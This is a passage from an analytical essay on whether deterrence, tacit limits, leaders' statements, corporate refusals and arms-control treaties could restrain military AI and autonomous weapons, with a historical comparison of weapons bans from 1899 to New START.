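Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about information. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate when they cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a fast, open race could be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, since competing companies already cut corners on safety. Openness could reduce the risk that concerns Kreps, wars that start through misjudgement, but raise the risk in the model, accidents in the winner's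 laboratory. To build trust in a stag hunt, a state most needs to know whether its rival is holding back, which is different from knowing how close that rival is to winning.

### Fear of retaliation

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and since 1949 the fear that a rival might respond in kind has restrained their use. This fear has not stopped nine states from owning nuclear weapons, and it does little against weapons that both sides already use. Ukraine and Russia both attack with drones that steer themselves, so neither can deter the other by threatening to start using them.

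Fear of retaliation can also encourage automation. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s worried that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that they considered a fully automatic system to launch the surviving missiles, but rejected it even though they had a rival, a use for the system and no treaty against it. The system they put into service in 1985, Perimeter, left the last decision to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Hoffman's account relies heavily on former Soviet officials, but if it is right, law is not the only restraint on automating at least one military function, the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

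Whether this fear would survive a singularity depends on whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power in a single strike. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it could not. The attacker could never test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off outside networks. A rough calculation supports him. If a state has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 percent. This assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. An AI that broke into the command system might disable all of them at once, which is why isolating that system is so important.

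Fearon's argument is stronger than the claim that a lead of several generations would make old arsenals useless, but leaders would also have to believe Fearon. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state might attack just because it feared that a rival was close to a disarming strike. Fear of retaliation could then fail to prevent an attack even though the retaliation would have worked.

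### Unspoken limits in war

Enemies sometimes limit a war without any agreement. In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, American aircraft generally left air bases in China alone, and Chinese and Soviet aircraft did not bomb American bases in Japan. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that unspoken limits have to be conspicuous. A river or a national border works because each side can see where it is and whether the enemy has crossed it. The restraint in Korea lasted three years, until the armistice. Armies on the battlefields of Europe refrained from using gas for longer in the Second World War, but a treaty already forbade it, so their restraint is harder to attribute to an unspoken limit alone.

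A rule that a person must approve each strike would work poorly as an unspoken limit, because an army that examines a drone's wreckage may learn what its software could do but can't tell whether a person approved the strike. Limits on place or target, such as no self-targeting drones over cities or near nuclear bases, would work better because the other side could see the results.

Most Ukrainian and Russian units still have a person choose the target. Ukrainian developers explain this by the risk of hitting the wrong thing, and none has described it as a response to Russian restraint, so it doesn't look like an unspoken agreement between the two sides. If it were, each side would change its practice soon after the other did, however good its software was.

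Unspoken limits also depend on leaders noticing what the enemy is refraining from and responding in time. After a singularity, battles might be over before anyone noticed such restraint. New kinds of weapons could also appear faster than two enemies could work out the limits by trial and error.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), called it the two countries' first such statement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included a similar statement.

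Two years later neither government had publicly abandoned the statement, but it's hard to show that it restrained either of them, because neither had announced a plan to automate nuclear launch and both already had good reasons not to. The statement doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance, and either government can drop it at will. It also doesn't cover anything before the decision, including any AI system that warns a president of incoming missiles.

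Its successor is broader and vaguer. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI differently within one interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would stop a drone from choosing a lorry as a target by itself, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave every target to machines.

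Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two governments had agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such talks could provide some of the reassurance that a stag hunt requires, and the two governments might also use them to agree on what "involved" means.

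The nuclear statement is more likely to survive a singularity than most promises about AI, because states give up little by keeping it. A state that can wait to retaliate has no need to do so automatically. That would change if it began to doubt that its submarines could stay hidden or that its orders would get through, the kind of fear that led to Perimeter.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

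*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can restrain each other by threatening sabotage. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would first spy on the project, then secretly disrupt it with cyberattacks, and if that failed, attack the power plants or data centres it depended on. Knowing this, neither would make the bid. The paper argues that the threat already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

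Sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose a successful attack cuts the lone racer's payoff in the first table from 5 to 1. If the chance of success is above one in four, the expected payoff from racing alone falls below the 4 each state gets from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

No government is publicly known to have slowed an AI project out of fear of sabotage, and work at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up in 2026. The threat is also difficult to use because spies would have to recognise a dangerous project after it had begun but before it succeeded, with no agreed sign to look for. Mueller's survey of how a state could avert such attacks begins with hardening and hiding its facilities, which would weaken the threat. He adds that the victim of a secret attack may not know whom to punish, which makes sabotage tempting but could also lead the victim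 to retaliate against the wrong country.

Past attacks on nuclear projects also suggest that attacking a rival's AI project could backfire. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. An AI project could be easier to move and hide than a reactor, especially if better methods reduced the computing power it needed.

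Sabotage is meant to prevent one country from getting through a singularity alone, so it is of little use once a country has done so and can defend itself. It also does not keep people in charge of ordinary strikes. It might even reduce human control, since a data centre at risk of attack by drones and malware needs defences that react faster than guards can.

### Companies that refuse

Armies buy much of their AI from companies, and a company can refuse to sell. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Maven. The promise applied only to Google, and Maven continued with other suppliers. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

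Anthropic had a stronger position in early 2026 because Claude was then the only such model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current models were too unreliable and that the safeguards such weapons would need did not yet exist. He also said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on reliability.

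The next day, 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. By 1 May, eight companies, including Google, had agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner.

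The courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for criticism and calling the government's supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

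The government has a serious case. The appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered necessary and covered by contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may turn down the military's business, but an army can't base its plans on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic denied ever trying to limit its technology case by case.

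Anthropic's refusal restrained very little of what the military was already doing. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's two exceptions also did not cover intelligence analysis or planning, so they left the military free to use Claude in Maven during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

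OpenAI has also kept a limit, though a weaker one on paper. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company lists directing autonomous weapons among the uses it rules out. But the contract bars this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't mean a person must approve each strike. OpenAI says the contract fixes today's rules in place even if the government later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and American contract law that the contract probably doesn't do this.

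OpenAI's technical limit may matter more. The company runs its models only in data centres, with its own safety software and staff, and does not install them on drones or other weapons. A drone with a working data link could still receive its targets from a model in a data centre, unless OpenAI's staff or software detected and stopped this.

Limits that companies set because of faults in today's AI would probably not survive a singularity. If machines became more reliable than soldiers, Amodei's main objection would no longer apply, leaving only his objection about oversight. A singularity could also give one company a long lead. Its refusal would be much harder to get around than Anthropic's was in February, so the government would have more reason to force it to comply. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened during the February dispute to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that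 lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

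## Comparing treaties that limited new weapons

A company can drop its own limits on military AI at any time, as Google did in 2025, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty. The forecast's fourth proposition concerns whether a treaty could stop military autonomy from growing, and most of the evidence on this comes from treaties on older weapons.

Anyone comparing treaties can easily get the answer they want by choosing which ones to include. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, bases its argument for banning autonomous weapons on the success of one treaty, the ban on blinding lasers. The law professor Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replies that autonomous weapons have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban, than with blinding lasers. A fair comparison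 should list the cases before looking at how they ended, then consider whether states stopped developing each weapon or only stopped using it, and whether they would have held back without a treaty.

### Rules that broke in the world wars

In 1899, 26 governments met in The Hague and agreed on rules for weapons that barely existed. One declaration imposed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an American officer, had argued against a permanent ban. He said the balloons of the day drifted with the wind and would kill at random, but a future aircraft that a pilot could steer might hit the right target and shorten a battle. Supporters of autonomous weapons make much the same argument today.

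The ban expired before aircraft became useful weapons. Governments renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France, Russia and Italy did not join. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911, and German airships were bombing English towns by January 1915. These attacks did not violate the ban because Italy and Germany had not accepted its renewal.

The conference also forbade shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. States could still make and study such shells, and nobody checked whether they followed the rule. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed it, arguing that gas was no crueller than torpedoing a ship at night and drowning hundreds of sailors. Every major power except the United States eventually joined. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas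 to the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders argued that the rule did not apply because a cylinder is not a shell. That argument did not cover the gas shells both sides fired later in the war. Gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers by 1918.

The rules on submarines failed for a more practical reason. By long custom, a warship could sink a merchant ship only after bringing the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaces to do this gives up concealment, its main protection, and has no room for another ship's crew. Germany followed the custom for parts of the First World War and abandoned it entirely in February 1917. The naval powers nevertheless wrote it into a protocol in 1936, and almost fifty states had joined by 1939, including Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States.

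On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, after the submarine's captain mistook it for an armed ship. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 London Protocol on submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had fought the same way.

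*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that states at first held back in both submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, until war showed how hard the limits were to follow. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike could also be hard to follow in war. The drone would need a working radio link, which the enemy can jam, much as a submarine had to surface to obey the limits, where the enemy could sink it.

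### Gas in the Second World War

In 1925, governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but allowed states to develop and stockpile them. Many states joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, which turned the protocol into a promise not to use these weapons first. It did not provide for inspections.

Italy had joined, and used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan had signed without ratifying and used gas in China. Yet no army used gas as a weapon on the battlefields of Europe between 1939 and 1945, although the main powers all had it. Germany also had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not know about. (The Nazi regime did use gas to murder millions of people in its death camps.)

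Other causes probably did more than the Geneva Protocol to prevent gas warfare in Europe during the Second World War. Italy and Japan used gas against Ethiopia and China, which could not respond in kind, while Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities. In 1943 a German chemical expert mistakenly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, which discouraged Germany from using its own. The German army also relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on German cities "in cold blood". They advised against it because they doubted it would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

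The United States had not ratified the protocol but still refrained from using gas. President Roosevelt promised not to use it first and threatened to retaliate if an enemy did. The protocol may still have helped by giving everyone the same simple limit to watch, since "no gas" is easier to observe than "not much gas". Explaining why a banned weapon went unused requires considering how the enemy could have retaliated, as well as the treaty itself.

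### Banning the arsenal as well as its use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes much further than the protocol. It forbids developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and chemical plants. Members have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they declared, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

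The Chemical Weapons Convention has removed a larger arsenal under inspection than any other treaty. But by the time it was agreed, chemical weapons were less valuable to the leading powers, which had nuclear weapons and troops well protected against chemical attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks.

Syria tested the convention hardest. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it did not give up everything, and investigators blamed its forces for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Inspectors had removed most of what Syria needed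 for much larger attacks. They could not prevent these smaller ones, but they later helped establish who was responsible. Chlorine was especially hard to remove because Syria needed it to purify water.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also bans development and possession, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme, but as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*, they learned its scale only after one of its leading scientists,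 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

No party to the convention is known to have used biological weapons in war, but this too has other explanations. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, more than five years before the convention came into force and while the Soviet Union still had them. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its arsenal. The Soviet case is the more worrying precedent for AI, since a laboratory that trains military software can look even more like a civilian business than Biopreparat did.

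### Orbit and the seabed

Two treaties that limit where countries may place nuclear weapons have no confirmed violations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids fixing them to the ocean floor beyond coastal waters. The United States, Russia and China belong to both. Neither treaty has its own inspectors, though Seabed Treaty members may observe one another's activities and take complaints to the UN Security Council.

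The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed applied to places where those weapons were not very useful. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to repair. A launcher on the seabed, unlike a submarine, cannot move away once the enemy has found it. Missiles on land and in submarines already worked better, so the two treaties are weak evidence that law can make states give up weapons they want.

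The Soviet Union came close to breaching the orbital ban. From 1969 to 1983 it deployed a missile that could send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed one circuit. The American government accepted that this did not violate the treaty. The ban may face a harder test, because in 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

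### Limits that held and then ended

Some treaties worked for years, until a member no longer wanted them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They scrapped ships and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. According to Scharre and Lamberth, a main motive was to avoid an expensive arms race. The countries could count each other's battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build in large, visible shipyards.

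The limits on battleships largely held until the treaty ended in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japan then built the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum size. While the treaty was in force, navies kept developing what it still allowed. The powers raced to build cruisers, and the United States and Japan turned unfinished big-gun ships into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that later dominated the Pacific war. Limiting drones that choose their own targets might similarly push armies to automate planning instead.

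The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted development more directly. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two sites each against long-range missiles, and banned them from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. A 1974 change reduced the limit to one site each. Each side checked the other by satellite. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build a national missile defence. The limits had lasted thirty years, but missile defence did not work well for most of that time. The United States had closed its one permitted site in 1976, within months of declaring it operational.

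The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is better evidence, because it removed weapons that both sides had wanted enough to deploy. From 1987 it banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched as the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014, more than a decade after the inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned range 16 days later. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

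New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and could carry out 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the numbers barely changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department found no large-scale breach, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. With the limits gone, each country could nearly double its arsenal by loading every missile and bomber to capacity.

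President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. China refused to join any talks on nuclear disarmament, saying the two larger powers should cut first. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

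Whether these treaties count as successes depends on when they are judged. The ABM Treaty would have counted as a success in 2000 and a failure in 2005. For a forecast that runs past a technological singularity, the exit clause matters as much as the prohibition. The ABM and INF treaties allowed a party to leave with six months' notice, which could be long enough to develop several new generations of military software in a period of very fast progress.

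### Treaties made without the main military powers

When the great powers would not agree to ban landmines, other governments went ahead without them. In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to forbid them. Canada then invited willing states to sign a complete ban the following year, and 122 did so in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty forbids using, making, stockpiling and transferring the mines. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. They report on their progress each year, but there is no standing inspectorate. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

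The Ottawa treaty bans mines that a person's presence or touch sets off, but soldiers may still detonate similar devices by remote control. This distinction between weapons that a victim triggers and weapons that a person decides to fire makes the treaty unusually relevant to autonomy. The distinction was fairly easy to draw because anyone who takes a mine apart can see how it works.

Norway followed the Canadian example with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Some don't explode on landing and kill civilians later. By UN estimates, Israel had fired up to 4 million bomblets into Lebanon in the 2006 war. That November, the CCW again failed to agree on talks about a ban, and Norway announced a separate process. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. They worked on drafts in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and completed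 the text in Dublin in May 2008. The Dublin rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block the treaty. Nobody called for a vote, and 107 states adopted it.

The states that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions made compromises to reach agreement quickly. Members may still fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, a concession that kept many NATO countries on board. The treaty also exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can disable itself, and is designed to detect and attack a single target. This exemption was meant to spare civilians, and it probably does. But it also means that the treaty permits some bomblets that find their own targets while banning many unguided ones. A humanitarian rule can therefore push armies towards autonomy when autonomous weapons are more precise than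 the alternatives.

Neither treaty restrained the main states involved in the war in Ukraine. Russia has laid mines across huge areas, both sides have fired cluster munitions, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster shells from 2023 and anti-personnel mines from 2024. Ukraine, which belongs to the mine treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

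In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not safely give up a weapon that a likely attacker used freely. About 160 states remain in the mine treaty, most of them with no such neighbour. These treaties did change what many armies own, and they may have made mines less acceptable even to non-members. The United States, for example, has hardly used anti-personnel mines itself since 1991. But if the United States, China and Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, neighbours that joined would, like Finland under the mine treaty, be giving up a weapon that the country next door could still use.

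### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is the precedent that campaigners and critics have argued about most. It came out of a conference that governments had called to discuss landmines. A portable laser can permanently destroy part of a soldier's retina from up to a kilometre away. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a rule against such weapons in 1986, but most governments thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck, a lawyer with the International Committee of the Red Cross, took part in the negotiations. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish how the lasers damaged eyes and how losing their sight affected people.

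Some military officials objected to a ban on moral grounds, asking why blinding a soldier should be illegal when killing one was not. Others worried about the lasers that armies already used to measure distances and guide bombs, which could blind someone by accident. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed having one at all.

Two products then made the issue urgent. At an arms fair that spring, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber", and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was about to buy the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. Its stated purpose was to jam enemy optics, but it could also blind people.

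The American position changed within weeks. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. On 31 August the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser (Human Rights Watch, *Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1995). The next day, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and supported talks to ban them. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the wording, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the programme. The conference adopted the ban on 13 October.

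### What the laser protocol forbids

The protocol forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their purposes. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean that blinding had to be the weapon's only purpose, while the Americans thought one purpose among several was enough. At the Red Cross's urging, negotiators wrote the American reading into the text. States also may not transfer the weapons to anyone, and must train their troops to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

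Ten states wanted to forbid production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the conference dropped the idea. It also dropped an Austrian proposal that members consult one another about compliance problems. The resulting treaty bans use and transfer but provides no inspectors and no procedure for complaints.

Accidental blinding remains legal, including by lasers aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception cannot cover a laser aimed at binoculars, because the beam would pass through the lenses and blind the person holding them, and that would not be an accident. A government could still argue the opposite, and no tribunal exists to settle the dispute.

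The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. An undated copy of the UN record, vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 members, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States.

### How well has the laser ban held?

The main reason for calling the protocol a success is that no army is known to have used a blinding laser in battle since. Human Rights Watch was probably wrong to go further in 2015 and write that the weapons had never been produced. Norinco made 22 ZM-87 lasers and apparently sold several abroad before the protocol took effect, according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*. Britain had also put a laser for dazzling pilots on warships in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck counts as the only blinding laser any country had deployed.

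Suspicious incidents have also occurred outside war. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship off the coast of Washington state, but nobody confirmed that the ship carried a laser. In March 2003, North Korean forces shone a laser at two American helicopters near the border with South Korea. UPI's *N. Korea fired laser at troops* (2003) relayed a newspaper report in which an unnamed official called the devices "blinding laser weapons". North Korea has never joined the protocol, so even a confirmed attack would not have broken it.

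China's later laser guns are harder to judge. *China*, a page on a laser-safety website, reports that in December 2015 *PLA Daily* described some of the army's equipment as "home-made blinding laser weapons", and concludes that they appeared to violate the protocol. But the maker of one model in the newspaper's photographs says its beam blinds people for ten to 60 seconds, and the protocol covers only permanent blindness. Whether the blindness is temporary or permanent may depend only on distance. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser that dazzles at long range will permanently blind at close range.

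The ban did not stop laser weapons in general, and was never intended to. American forces used a laser to shoot down three drug-cartel drones near the Mexican border in August 2026 (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*).

### Is the laser ban a model for autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch argues that the ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for banning autonomous weapons, because governments had similar worries about both and banned the lasers in time. Blinding lasers were likely to be as cheap as rifles, so experts at the Red Cross meetings expected any monopoly held by rich countries to last 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped persuade armies that it was better for nobody to have the lasers than for everybody to have them. Cheap drones might lead armies to the same conclusion. Human Rights Watch also notes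 that the ban on blinding lasers did not harm range-finders or eye surgery, and expects a ban on autonomous weapons to be equally harmless to driverless cars.

Crootof's main objection is that armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers, because they could still use other lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, aim weapons and even kill. Autonomous weapons can do things that no substitute can, such as react faster than a person or operate where a soldier could not survive. Governments also knew exactly what a blinding laser was, but they still disagree about which existing weapons count as autonomous. Investigators can recognise a blinding laser from its design and its victims' injuries, whereas autonomy is hidden in software. Of a dozen features that Crootof links with successful bans, only an active public campaign clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

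Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this. It conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but concluded that this made a ban "even more pressing". That is a reason for governments to agree to a ban, but it does not make them more likely to agree or comply, and they will be most reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform war. Crootof's argument is stronger. The case for a pre-emptive ban has also weakened since 2015, when, according to the memorandum, fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Ukraine and Russia now use many of their components every day.

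Crootof's critique leaves out how close the United States came to buying the weapon. The government approved a contract for fifty prototypes, so it presumably wanted them, but it cancelled the programme five weeks later. The Pentagon said that the laser did not fit its new policy and that it hoped to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading, and it pointed to the talks in Vienna. So the campaign and the negotiations very probably changed what the army bought. Norinco also seems to have taken its laser off the market.

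But the protocol did not bind anyone until 1998, and it did not bind the United States until 2009. For more than 13 years, the American military went without a weapon it had been about to buy, under a policy that the Pentagon could have changed. This counts against the claim that only law can restrain an army. It is also good evidence that working towards a law can restrain a government before the law exists, at least when the government can easily do without the weapon.

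### The treaties side by side

| Limit | Were the main powers in? | Inspections | What happened | Did development stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Not after 1907 | None | Expired; bombing from 1911 | No |
| Gas shells, 1899 | All but the US | None | Broke in the First World War | No |
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes | None | Largely held until 1936 | Moved to cruisers and carriers |
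| Use of gas, 1925 | Not the US or Japan until the 1970s | None | Broke in Ethiopia and China, held in Europe | No |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Yes | None | Broke from 1939 | No |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967, and on the seabed, 1971 | Yes, but France stayed out of the seabed treaty | None for satellites; observation at sea | No confirmed violation | Mostly; Soviet part-orbit missile |
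| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | None | No known use in war by a member | No; secret Soviet programme |
| Missile defences (ABM), 1972 | US and Soviet Union | Satellites | Held, with one major violation, until 2002 | Partly |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1987 | US and Soviet Union | On site until 2001 | Removed 2,692 missiles; ended 2019 | For about two decades |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | On site | Removed declared stocks; Syria kept using gas | Mostly |
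| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes, the US from 2009 | None | No known use in battle | Mostly; dazzlers continued |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | No | Annual reports | Five European states left in 2025–26 | Among members |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | No | Annual reports | Lithuania left in 2025; wide use in Ukraine | Among members |
| Long-range nuclear forces (New START), 2010 | US and Russia | On site until 2020 | Numbers largely held; expired 2026 | No; it limited numbers only |

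## Finding the conditions under which a legal limit holds

Inspections alone do not explain which of these fourteen limits held. The laser ban has largely held without inspections, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019 despite years of them. Researchers have therefore looked for other conditions, such as how useful the weapon is, how much people loathe it, how clear the rule is, and how well each side can observe the other.

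### Features of the weapon and of the ban

Two American law professors drew up lists of such conditions in the same year. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, identified six features that make a weapon accept or resist regulation. Crootof (2015) identified eight factors behind successful bans, meaning bans that states adopted and that then limited the weapon's use. The lists overlap in three places:

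| Question | Watts | Crootof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the weapon effective? | Effective weapons resist regulation | Effective weapons resist bans |
| Can something else do the same job? | | A substitute helps |
| Is it new? | Mixed record | |
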